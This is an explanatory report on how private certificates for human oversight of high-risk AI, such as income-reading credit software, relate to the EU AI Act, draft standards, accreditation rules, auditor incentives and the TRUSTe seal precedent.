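Point (b) requires the vendor to enable awareness, but many of the causes that Laux and Ruschemeier list lie with the lender. If underwriters with 90 files a day accept everything, the vendor may have done all it could. Evidence of bias would show that something failed, but somebody would still have to find out whether the screen or the workload caused it.

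### Who may assess the system, and from when

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must either assess the system's conformity with the Act itself or have it assessed by an outside body, and Article 43 determines which. An outside assessment generally requires a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this task. The dates in the table come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

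| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by certain EU product laws, such as those on medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the product law prescribes, which may be a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

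The European Commission's *Article 43* summary explains that a provider of a biometric system can avoid an outside assessor only by following harmonised standards or common specifications. European bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission can adopt common specifications where such standards are missing. Similarly, if a product law allows manufacturers to assess themselves on the basis of harmonised standards, they may do so only if they have also applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements, including human oversight.

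The income software belongs in the second row. Under *Article 43*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its original text, providers of such systems follow an "internal control" procedure without a notified body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design and development process is consistent with that documentation, but no outsider has to watch an underwriter use the product.

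A private certificate can add an independent opinion, but it cannot replace this procedure or become an official certificate. The Omnibus also added a list of codes for the systems that a notified body may assess. The list covers regulated products and three kinds of biometric system, but not credit scoring. The AI Act therefore provides no "notified body approval" for credit software, even if a certification body offers to sell it to a lender.

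The vendor also makes the initial decision on whether its software is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III uses if they pose no significant risk, for instance because the system only performs a preparatory task. The vendor might argue that reading payslips is such a task, but the exemption never covers systems that profile people. The vendor must document its assessment and give it to authorities on request. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exemption because people may rely too much even on a system that is only meant to support them.

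Most high-risk requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026. EU legislators postponed them to fixed later dates because standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission had instead proposed making the start depend on when supporting measures were ready. With fixed dates, Article 14 will apply to credit scoring in December 2027 even if the standard on human oversight is unfinished. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which may clarify some of the terms that remain open.

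If a vendor lawfully sells the first unit of its software before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to that type and model only after a significant change in design. A lender could therefore buy software in 2029 that Article 14 does not cover. A private scheme with equivalent requirements would be more useful for that software than for a product the law already covers. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

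### The draft European standard

A product that complies with a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity once the European Commission has cited that standard in the Official Journal of the European Union. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the authorities then bear the burden of proving that the product does not conform. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, which an annex to each standard maps to its clauses. Writing "aligned with Article 14" on a scheme's certificate does not create this presumption.

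The planned standard for human oversight is prEN 18229-3:2026. The committee originally combined human oversight with logging, which now has its own part, prEN 18229-1. DIN, the German standards institute, says Part 3 contains requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It will therefore be more useful for assessing the vendor than the lender.

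The draft's contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has risk management headings for the reaction timeframe, for overload and conflict, and for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Most of the branded schemes leave these questions open. In lending, for example, an override that works in a demonstration is of little use if the loan is approved before the underwriter has read the file, or if the underwriter receives 50 warnings at once.

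The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review resembles work "over the loop", and continuous monitoring resembles work "on the loop". Alert-triggered intervention corresponds to AIUC-1's flagging of high-risk outputs. The draft has no category heading for approval of every output before it takes effect, though it may cover this elsewhere, so a scheme built around an approval button may be difficult to place in its categories.

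Another group of headings lists four functions separately: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and bringing the system to a safe state. Schemes often group these under "override", but each function places different requirements on the software. An underwriter can disregard a figure by not using it, while reversing it may mean recalling a decision that the lender has already sent to the applicant. The draft also has a heading on limits to the residual risk in connection with measures that deployers implement. Depending on the wording, this could stop a vendor from using the manual to pass its hardest safety problems to the lender.

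The heading "Testing for automation bias" is the most relevant to a buyer who wants to know whether oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier had proposed that standards refer to the state of research on human-AI interaction. They thought the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement empirically, but expected little appetite for requiring such expensive tests for all high-risk systems. The draft does cover automation bias, but according to the contents list it does so in no more than a page, whereas the rules for remote biometric identification run from page 24 to page 26. The heading leaves open decisive details, such as whether the test involves real reviewers, whether they see wrong outputs, and how many they are allowed to miss.

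DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. It still lists the document as a draft and gives no enquiry result. The next step may be quick, because the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 for the AI standards that the Commission had requested (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). If the enquiry has a positive outcome and they skip the formal vote, they will address the comments only in the next version. If that happens with Part 3, a justified objection to a weak bias test would not change the first edition. The Commission would still have to review the published standard and cite it before anyone could rely on a presumption of conformity.

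### What the ISO/IEC documents can and cannot support

ISO/IEC 42105 is a draft guide to human oversight. ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, describes the guide's subject as human control and monitoring of AI systems, for organisations of all types. The entry puts the guide at stage 40.20, the start of the international ballot on a draft, as of 24 November 2025. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) also lists it as a draft, with a German enquiry that ended on 16 February 2026. Because the document offers guidance, a scheme owner who wants to certify clients against it must first turn its advice into pass-or-fail requirements. Two owners could derive quite different requirements, so the buyer should ask to see them.

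ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard behind Mortgage Magic's certificate, contains requirements. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2025) lists a Slovenian adoption of the standard from October 2025. National adoption gives a standard no special status under the AI Act, because the presumption of conformity depends on citation in the Official Journal.

European bodies can adopt international standards, but the Commission objects that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system required by the Act. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the European standard drafted to fill this gap, explains the difference. In the new draft, "quality" means compliance with the Act's obligations for providers. Providers must not be free to choose from a list of controls, as they are under ISO/IEC 42001, because they cannot choose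 which legal duties to fulfil.

Smith notes that the European draft standard, prEN 18286, includes an annex mapping its structure to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to the older standard can reuse part of its documentation. But even full compliance with prEN 18286, once it is cited, is intended to support a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, on quality management. The vendor would need separate evidence for Article 14, on human oversight.

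### A worked comparison

To see how a comparison works in practice, take three generic scheme requirements, similar to some of those in GCAIS-STD-006:

- **Trigger:** The organisation defines conditions under which a person must review an output before anyone acts on it.
- **Override:** Authorised staff can change or reverse an output, and the organisation tests this function once a year.
- **Log:** The organisation records each human intervention with its date, reviewer and reason.

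The table compares them with the five points of Article 14(4), first by wording and then by what an assessor would actually test.

| Article 14(4) | Nearest requirement | Match by wording | Match by test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Trigger and log | Partly met | Partly met |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | None | Absent | Absent |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | None | Absent | Absent |
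| (d) Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Override | Met | Partly met |
| (e) Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Override | Partly met | Absent |

A seller could use the third column to advertise that the scheme "addresses" three of the five points, but according to the last column, it fully meets none of them.

Point (d) shows the difference most clearly. To pass the scheme's annual test, an IT employee might change an income figure in a sample file and confirm that the software saves it. Article 14 concerns what the assigned reviewer can do in any particular situation. At the lender, underwriters may need a manager's approval to change a figure, or the button may appear only on files that a trigger has selected. An IT employee with full permissions and a suitable file would notice neither problem.

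Point (e) and the scheme share the idea of "intervention", but the scheme's override does not stop the software. While an underwriter corrects one figure, the software continues to process the other files. If it has begun to misread a new payslip format, somebody has to stop it.

The trigger deserves its "partly met" for point (a), but it can catch only the kinds of anomaly that someone defined in advance. Return to the invented month with 1,000 income figures, of which 40 are wrong. Suppose that the software sends figures to an underwriter only when its own confidence is low, and that this selects 12 of the 40 errors. If underwriters catch three-quarters of the errors they see, the overall detection rate is

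(12 / 40) × 0.75 = 22.5 per cent,

or 9 errors out of 40. Even perfect underwriters could not exceed 30 per cent. An assessor who confirms that the trigger works as configured learns nothing about the 28 errors that the software was confident about.

The Act's logging requirement is in Article 12, not Article 14(4). High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. An automatic record might show that an underwriter accepted a wrong figure after two seconds, which a log of interventions alone would omit.

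It also matters who holds the certificate. If the lender holds it, the assessor examined the lender's arrangements, which are relevant to the lender's duties under Article 26. The vendor could not use that certificate to show that its product meets Article 14 for other customers, who may have different settings and staff.

A buyer can make such a table more reliable by asking the scheme owner to add the test behind each mark, including who performs it, under what conditions and what counts as a failure. For point (d), a suitable test would check that when an underwriter with ordinary permissions changes a figure in a file that no trigger selected, the loan decision uses the new figure.

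## How accreditation bodies evaluate the scheme itself

If a lender asks a scheme owner to explain the test behind each requirement, the owner can refuse. But the owner of a private scheme has to disclose how it works and why before certification bodies can issue accredited certificates under it, because ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, requires them to have a procedure for deciding whether a scheme is suitable. Accreditation is usually voluntary, so if an owner sells certificates without it, perhaps nobody outside the company has examined the scheme.

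### The rules and the 2026 merger

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which was the global association of accreditation bodies for certification, set the worldwide minimum requirements in *Criteria for Evaluation of Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2022), known as MD 25. In Europe, EA's members also follow a more detailed document, EA-1/22, whose current version became binding on them in May 2024.

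IAF no longer exists. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over its work and that of ILAC, its counterpart for laboratories, on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). The new body's *Approved Resolutions* (2025) kept IAF's mandatory documents in force for peer evaluations, in which accreditation bodies check one another, until replacements were ready. UKAS (2026), the British accreditation body, reported in August that Global ACI-TECH-3-019 replaces the 2023 edition of MD 25 "with no substantive change to text".

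So the merger changed the document's name and number but not its substance. The European rules may change more, because EA (2026) listed EA-1/22 as under revision in June.

The merger did have a practical effect on some scheme owners. IAF used to endorse certain private schemes for worldwide recognition, and IAF (2025) added elements of MD 25 to the endorsement procedure shortly before the merger. Endorsed schemes keep their recognition only if their owners join the new organisation as stakeholder members. If a seller advertises an "IAF-endorsed" scheme, a buyer should check that it is still recognised.

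### From application to acceptance

Suppose a company writes an oversight scheme for lenders and wants certification bodies in several European countries to use it. Under EA's common procedure, the company approaches one national accreditation body, normally the one in its own country. This "home" body evaluates the scheme on behalf of all EA members, none of which may offer accreditation for it during the evaluation. The other members then have 30 days to comment on the home body's report. If they object and cannot reach agreement, an EA committee decides, by vote if necessary.

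Other accreditation bodies do not have to offer accreditation for an accepted scheme, but those that do must follow the home body's decisions. EA keeps its list of accepted schemes in a members-only area, but each national body must publish which schemes it offers accreditation for, so a lender can look there. A June 2024 copy of the list (EA, 2024) contains about 35 schemes, many for food, animal feed and plastics. None is for human oversight of AI, but the list predates AIUC-1 and GCAIS-STD-006.

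The details vary by country. UKAS's *Evaluation of Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2019) explains that UKAS usually evaluates a new scheme when a certification body applies for accreditation to use it, although the scheme owner can also apply alone. NABCB (2026), the Indian accreditation body, evaluates a scheme when the first certification body applies and does not repeat the work for later applicants, though it may re-evaluate the scheme after major changes. MD 25 allows accreditation bodies to do the whole evaluation remotely, so one could accept an oversight scheme without watching a reviewer work.

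### What the owner has to provide

The table compares the 2022 version of MD 25 with the 2023 version of EA-1/22. "Recommended" marks provisions that use the word "should", which a scheme owner can meet in another way if it shows the alternative is equivalent.

| Subject | MD 25 | EA-1/22 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | An organisation responsible for developing and maintaining the scheme | A legal entity, or a defined part of one, with authority to change the scheme |
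| Public criteria | Mandatory, including the assessment process | Mandatory |
| Scheme validation | Recommended, in seven steps | Mandatory, with a completed test period |
| Agreements | Legally enforceable; certification bodies use the scheme without additions or reductions | Only with accredited certification bodies, which use the scheme unchanged |
| Control of the mark | Licence or other enforceable rules recommended | Evidence that the owner has protected the mark and set rules for its use |
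| Complaints | Procedure mandatory | A question in the guidance for owners |
| Surveillance of certificate holders | Description of the method recommended, if applicable | Frequency and extent of checks, where applicable |

Some of these requirements would exclude a careless oversight scheme. GCAIS-STD-006, for example, would need an identifiable legal owner before a European accreditation body could cooperate with it. The rule on agreements prevents a certification body from quietly dropping a difficult test for a good customer. It also prevents the body from adding its own requirements, which would make certificates with the same name mean different things.

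EA also wants evidence that competent people designed the scheme, that the market needs it and that the owner consulted interested parties. For a lending scheme, those parties should include loan applicants, who suffer from errors that lenders may not notice. EA's guidance also covers whether there is a significant risk of people misinterpreting the mark, and that risk is high for a seal with the words "human oversight".

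Under EA-1/22, the owner must also tell the home body about a planned revision to the scheme and document how the revision affects the original validation. If an owner removed a practical test to make audits cheaper, it would have to explain why the remaining requirements still achieved the scheme's purpose.

### Results with limits, and usefulness

MD 25 recommends that requirements be written, where applicable, as results or outcomes "together with limiting values and tolerances". EA-1/22 uses almost the same words, but with "shall" and "where pertinent". A limiting value is the worst result that still passes, and a tolerance is the deviation the scheme allows.

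The requirement "the organisation trains its reviewers" specifies an activity. An oversight scheme could instead specify a result, for example that underwriters in a test must catch at least 80 per cent of the seriously wrong income figures and wrongly change no more than 3 per cent of the correct ones. The second limit is necessary because underwriters could meet the first by rejecting every figure. These percentages are invented, but an assessor could measure both rates, and a lender would know what the certificate meant.

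The differences between oversight tasks are a good argument against setting one detection rate for every AI system. But a scheme could set different limits for different uses, or require each client to propose and justify its own. If a scheme owner says such limits are not "applicable" to oversight, the accreditation body should at least ask why the owner did neither.

The other important provision concerns usefulness. EA states that accepting a scheme implies no judgement on its usefulness, which leaves the owner entirely responsible for technical robustness and market acceptance. But the accreditation body must ensure that the owner's process for achieving both was "suitable and thorough". UKAS adds that the process should result in a scheme that "appears capable" of achieving its intended outcomes.

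EA's list of mandatory information is more demanding than the disclaimer suggests. The scheme owner must show that the scheme has successfully completed a test period and can consistently achieve its stated objectives. The scheme's methods should identify the characteristics the owner intends to certify, and its requirements should produce reliable, reproducible results. EA does not specify how long the test period must last, how many clients must take part or what the owner must compare them with.

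An accepted scheme can still leave a buyer without evidence that reviewers catch errors. The scheme's owner chooses its purpose, and validation tests the scheme only against that purpose. If the purpose is that "clients have documented oversight arrangements", the scheme can pass a thorough validation and an accreditation body can properly accept it, even if underwriters at certified lenders miss most wrong figures.

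The evidence for validation can also be weak. A note in IAF's text allows an owner to validate a scheme through pilot audits or by demonstrating that it builds on existing international or national standards. Pilot audits show that auditors can carry out the assessment, and a basis in ISO/IEC 42001 shows where the requirements came from, but an owner can use either method without anyone checking whether certified clients catch more errors than others. Neither MD 25 nor EA-1/22 expressly requires the owner to publish its validation report, so a buyer should ask for it and read the statement of purpose first.

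### A validation that fails at the third step

As an example, an invented scheme has the purpose "reviewers prevent harmful errors" and two requirements: every reviewer has completed a training course, and the software has a working override button. To check them, the assessor reads the training records and presses the button. The table applies the seven validation steps of MD 25 to this scheme.

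| Step | What the owner can show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the purpose | Reviewers prevent harmful errors | Passes, though "harmful" needs a definition |
| 2. Describe the requirements | Training and a working override | Passes |
| 3. Analyse whether the requirements suit the purpose | Trained reviewers with an override can still miss errors | Fails |
| 4. Describe the assessment methods | Read the records, press the button | Passes |
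| 5. Analyse whether the methods suit the requirements | The methods show whether both requirements are met | Passes |
| 6. Choose the type of assessment | Product certification of the software | Passes as a decision |
| 7. Analyse whether that type is appropriate | The reviewers work for the lender, not the vendor | Fails |

The scheme first fails at step 3. To prevent an error, an underwriter has to notice it, decide to act, and change the figure before the loan decision. The override makes the change possible, and training may help underwriters notice errors, but meeting these two requirements doesn't show that they notice them. Underwriters could meet both and still detect just 15 per cent of errors, as in the earlier invented month.

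Step 5 could mislead a hurried evaluator. The methods suit the two requirements, so the assessment looks rigorous and different assessors would probably reach the same result. Checking more records and pressing the button more times would make that result more reliable, but would not make it more relevant to the purpose.

The easiest fix is to narrow the purpose to "reviewers have completed training and can override the software". The scheme then passes step 3 if the certificate and the advertising claim only this. The owner would also have to limit the certificate to a specific lender, or certify only the override as a property of the vendor's product.

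The owner can instead keep its ambitious purpose and require results. It defines a harmful error, such as an income figure that is wrong by more than 5 per cent, and adopts the two limits on caught errors and wrongly changed figures. The assessor seeds the underwriters' normal queue with cases whose right answers are known, then counts the errors they miss and the correct figures they change. The training and override requirements can stay as supporting conditions.

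Step 5 now requires more work, because a small test gives unreliable results. Suppose that underwriters really catch 70 per cent of errors, so they ought to fail against a limit of 80 per cent. If the test contains 10 seeded errors, they pass by catching at least 8. The probability of catching exactly 8, 9 or 10, added together, is

0.233 + 0.121 + 0.028 = 0.382,

or about 38 per cent. With 100 seeded errors and a pass mark of 80, the probability falls below 2 per cent. The calculation assumes that all errors are equally hard to catch and that catching one does not affect the next. An owner who prescribed only 10 errors would have a relevant method, but not a reproducible one.

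At steps 6 and 7, the owner should switch from certifying the vendor's software to certifying the lender's process for reviewing income figures, which includes the software, the underwriters and their working conditions. It could do this through process certification under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services.

A test period could then show whether the repaired scheme works. The owner might assess a group of lenders and, some weeks later, give all of them a new set of seeded cases. If the lenders that passed the assessment caught no more of the seeded errors than those that failed, the certificate would be of little use to a buyer in predicting later performance. EA does not prescribe this comparison, but a positive result would be good evidence that the scheme can "consistently" achieve its objective.

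### Schemes with one assessor, and schemes that repeat the law

EA's procedure does not apply to a scheme used only by the certification body that created it. Nemko's AI Trust Mark would be excluded if only Nemko assessed products against it. The exclusion does not forbid accreditation, but the certification body validates its own scheme and may use EA's questions as guidance. The scheme also does not go through the 30-day consultation in which other accreditation bodies could object. MD 25 does not exclude these schemes.

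EA-1/22 also restricts voluntary schemes that repeat the law. A scheme may not contradict legal requirements or consist only of meeting them, unless the competent authority accepts this and the scheme is not confused with the authority's own duties. For example, a scheme owner might copy the five points of Article 14(4) of the AI Act and sell an "Article 14 certificate" for credit software. Once Article 14 applies, buyers could easily mistake such an accredited certificate for official approval, which the Act does not offer for this software. The owner would need the authority's acceptance, or requirements that go beyond the law, such as a minimum detection rate.

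MD 25 is more permissive. If a scheme contains legal requirements, it must make compliance with them a condition of certification, but MD 25 does not prohibit a scheme that consists only of legal requirements. An accreditation body outside EA might therefore accept a scheme that EA's members would reject on this ground.

### Data protection: regulators approve the criteria

Data-protection law gives the authorities a much larger role. Under Article 42 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, a company can obtain a certificate to help show that its processing of personal data complies with the law. Either a national data-protection authority or the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, must approve the scheme's criteria. Approval by the Board can lead to a common European seal.

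Article 43 of the GDPR requires certification bodies to be accredited by the data-protection authority, the national accreditation body or both. If the national accreditation body accredits them, it applies ISO/IEC 17065 and the data-protection authority's additional requirements. A certificate lasts at most three years, and the certified company remains fully responsible for complying with the GDPR.

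Europrivacy, which belongs to the European Centre for Certification and Privacy, went through both kinds of review. Regulators considered whether its criteria properly reflected the law, and the Board approved them as a European seal in October 2022. ACCREDIA, the Italian accreditation body, was the home body for the second review and considered whether certification bodies could operate the scheme competently. EA's list records a positive decision in March 2024, with ISO/IEC 17065 as the standard for certification bodies.

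An oversight scheme would benefit from the same division of work. A regulator loses no fees by rejecting criteria that are too easy, and it could require a scheme advertised as proof of effective oversight to measure the oversight's effects. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure for private human-oversight certificates. Even if it did, the regulator would approve only the criteria, and the certification body would still have to test how well a particular lender's underwriters perform.

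### Who may own a certification mark

The licences and rules that accreditation bodies look for are easier to enforce if the scheme's owner has registered its mark. Trade-mark law has a category for this called the certification mark, which indicates that someone has certified certain characteristics of products from different businesses. An ordinary trade mark indicates which business a product comes from.

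The EU Trade Mark Regulation and the UK's Trade Marks Act both bar the owner of a certification mark from running a business that supplies the kind of goods or services certified. In the United States, anyone who believes the registration harms them can ask for its cancellation if the owner produces or markets goods or services to which the mark is applied. The vendor of the income software therefore could not properly own a certification mark for income software and award it to its own product and those of its competitors.

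The restriction does not stop an owner from selling other services to the companies it certifies, such as advice on how to pass, which fall under the rules on auditors' independence. An owner can also try to avoid the restriction by registering its seal as an ordinary (individual) trade mark, but in the EU it then risks losing the mark. In *Gözze* (2017), a case about a cotton-flower label, the Court of Justice held that using an individual mark only as a quality label is not genuine use. A mark without genuine use for five years can be revoked.

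An applicant for an EU certification mark must also file regulations stating which characteristics the mark certifies, how the applicant tests them and how it supervises use of the mark. A lender can ask for these regulations and compare them with the advertising. If the regulations list only training and an override function, the mark's owner has no basis for presenting it as proof that reviewers catch errors.

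### Guidance for AI schemes in preparation

EA refers scheme owners to ISO/IEC 17067, a guide to designing certification schemes for products, processes and services. ISO and IEC are revising it to cover conformity assessment schemes in general. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the draft, ISO (2025), voting closed on 24 October 2025 and publication is due in March 2027. The draft has separate annexes on management systems, the certification of persons, and schemes that combine several types of object. The last annex could help owners of oversight schemes, who may need to assess software, reviewers and an organisation together.

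ISO/IEC 42007, a companion guide still in draft, will apply this approach to AI. ISO describes it as a high-level framework for developing and operating conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives 3 November 2026 as the end of the German public enquiry, and DAkkS, the German accreditation body, expects publication in late 2027.

ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early working draft from before the project formally began, takes MD 25 into account and lists properties that a scheme could certify, including "controllability" and, for systems in use, "effectiveness". It notes that conformity assessment is impossible unless a property can be described in a way that can be measured and assessed. For oversight, this would require a scheme owner to define effectiveness before certifying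 it.

The drafters let scheme owners choose which properties to cover, so an owner could follow the guide while certifying only controllability, for which a working override might be enough. They also recorded a disagreement about combining product certificates with ISO/IEC 42001. Supporters thought the combination would provide the strongest basis for trust. Critics replied that an organisation sets its own objectives under a management system, and these may fall short of what others expect.

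This early text contained only guidance, but the enquiry draft may differ. If a seller advertises a scheme as "certified to ISO/IEC 42007", a buyer should ask which requirements the assessor applied, as they should for ISO/IEC 42105.

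## Who audits, who pays and what auditors may see

A well-designed scheme still depends on the people who apply it. Suppose the invented lending scheme is repaired so that assessors plant wrong income figures in the underwriters' files and count how many the underwriters catch. An assessor who fears losing the lender as a client can plant easy errors, announce the test in advance or accept an excuse for every miss. An assessor who is allowed to see only documents can't run the test, yet a certificate from that assessor may look the same as one from a rigorous assessment.

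### The client chooses and pays

Usually the company under assessment chooses and pays its auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the most capable AI developers, warns that auditors who compete for audit contracts may end up rubber-stamping, as it says financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis. The fee should not depend on the result, but even then an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and this bias can be unconscious.

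The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits, keep auditing separate from consulting, and avoid depending on any one client. These safeguards are common in finance and information security. Other fields have limited each client's share to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that these figures suit a market with so few clients. A small firm that audits only human oversight would have the same problem. If it had eight clients paying equal fees, each would account for 12.5 per cent of the total, which exceeds the lower limit.

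The paper's other possible sources of funding include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and the business customers of AI companies. For example, several lenders that use the same income software could share the cost of an audit. The auditor would then work for the companies that lose money when the software overstates an income. Loan applicants, who are harmed when it understates their income, would still have no say in the audit. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these funding arrangements work and do not yet recommend any of them.

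Many scheme owners also license the auditors. Licensing can protect quality if the owner inspects the auditors' work and excludes careless firms. But an owner that earns money from every certificate may prefer auditors who bring in many clients and fail few of them. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI systems, leaves the audits to independent firms, and a firm that helps a client prepare may not audit that client.

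### AIUC as owner, tester and insurer

AIUC combines more of these roles than most scheme owners do. It owns AIUC-1, authorises the auditors, tests and insures the agents, issues the certificates and helps clients close gaps before the tests.

Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, argues in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls under review. Desai does not apply this argument to AIUC, and calls its joint product with the AICPA a promising step. Schellman also sells AI assurance. The outside auditor provides a second opinion on a client's controls, but it depends on AIUC for its authorisation.

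Selling insurance may make AIUC either a stricter or a more lenient certifier. It loses money when it certifies a dangerous agent and then has to pay claims, which gives it a reason to be strict that an ordinary certification body lacks. Brundage and colleagues make this argument for insurers in general, whom they call natural principals for auditing services. Two of the paper's many co-authors give AIUC as their affiliation. But AIUC also earns more by selling more certificates and policies, which may make it lenient because strictness drives customers away.

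Some simple arithmetic shows when each reading holds. Let *f* be what AIUC earns from a client in a year, *p* the probability of a claim and *L* the amount AIUC would pay. Accepting the client is profitable on average, before other costs, if

*f* > *p* × *L*.

If *f* is $60,000 and *L* is $1 million (both invented values), the break-even probability is 6 per cent. A client with a 4 per cent risk is worth accepting. If AIUC estimates another client's risk at 8 per cent, it can refuse the client, insist on improvements or raise the price above $80,000. A higher price protects AIUC just as well as a refusal, but the lender then sees the same certificate that a safer vendor holds.

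*L* also includes only the losses that AIUC insures. If a client buys the certificate without a policy, *L* is zero. If the software understates an applicant's income and the lender's underwriter accepts the figure, the applicant may never learn why the loan was refused, and nobody makes a claim. AIUC therefore has more incentive to be strict about errors that lead to large, visible claims. A lender that is reassured by this incentive should ask whether the vendor holds a policy, what its limit and exclusions are, and whether it covers errors that a human reviewer approved.

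### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe, a US company that began as a non-profit, sold privacy seals to websites. Its history is a well-documented example of what can happen when the client pays and the checks are light. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year, and TRUSTe relied mainly on their self-assessments.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with a trust seal deserved more trust than others. It tested for adverse selection, in which a service attracts the customers it should least want. Operators of untrustworthy sites have much to gain from looking trustworthy, so they may be especially keen to buy a seal that is easy to get.

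Edelman measured how sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites automatically, gave each registration form a new email address and counted the messages each address received. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million of the most popular sites with the lists of seal holders. He did the same for a competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine.

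| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Share untrustworthy | Share among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman shows with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, that a seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if

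P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites obtain it at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal (874 of 516,183), compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites (50 of 13,198). A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

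The association weakened but remained statistically significant when Edelman repeated the analysis with only those sites that had web forms or downloads. He restricted the sample because seal holders may have run more complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways. The association also persisted when he allowed for a site's popularity and type.

The study is much better evidence against TRUSTe's seal than for BBBOnLine's. BBBOnLine's good result is less secure than it looks in the table, because it rests on three untrustworthy sites and the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate even associated the BBBOnLine seal with lower trustworthiness, though that result was not significant either.

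Edelman also estimated that the share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's seal holders rose over time. None of the 28 sites holding the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measure, compared with 1.8 per cent of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure is lower than the one in the table because it includes less popular sites.) Edelman had no measurements from the early years, so he had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. The trend fits his explanation that respectable founding members gave the seal a reputation that weaker members later benefited from.

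TRUSTe also did little enforcement. By Edelman's count, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. He cites a report that it revoked only two certificates in ten years.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first. If so, the process was more than a formality, but neither claim shows that certified sites behaved better than others. A stronger defence is that SiteAdvisor tested for things the seal did not cover. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply with TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answered that ordinary users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general.

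In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that TRUSTe had agreed to settle charges of deceiving consumers. FTC (2015) summarised the complaint when it approved the final order the following March. TRUSTe had promised to recertify companies every year, but allegedly failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It also allegedly presented itself as a non-profit after becoming a for-profit company in 2008. According to Consumerist's *TRUSTe To Pay $200K Fine In Settlement With FTC* (2014), the company had to pay $200,000. The order also prohibits it from misrepresenting its certification process. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the charges.

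### What carries over to oversight certificates

Several conditions that weakened TRUSTe's seal could also weaken an oversight certificate. Vendors pay for the certificate, and those with the weakest oversight have much to gain from it. Buyers may assume it covers more than its criteria do. The certifier can save money by skipping a repeat assessment without anyone outside noticing. A lender should therefore ask for the date and report of the latest assessment as well as the certificate.

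Website visitors saw little more than a logo, but a business buyer such as a lender can ask for the full report, question the auditor and run its own test before buying. It may not do so, since many buyers use certificates to avoid this work.

Human oversight is harder to check from outside than a website's use of email addresses. SiteAdvisor could register on a website like any other visitor and count the junk mail. Nobody outside the lender can see an underwriter accept a wrong income figure, and the lender itself may not notice for years. To repeat Edelman's comparison for an oversight scheme, researchers would need to get access to certified and uncertified companies and test the reviewers at both.

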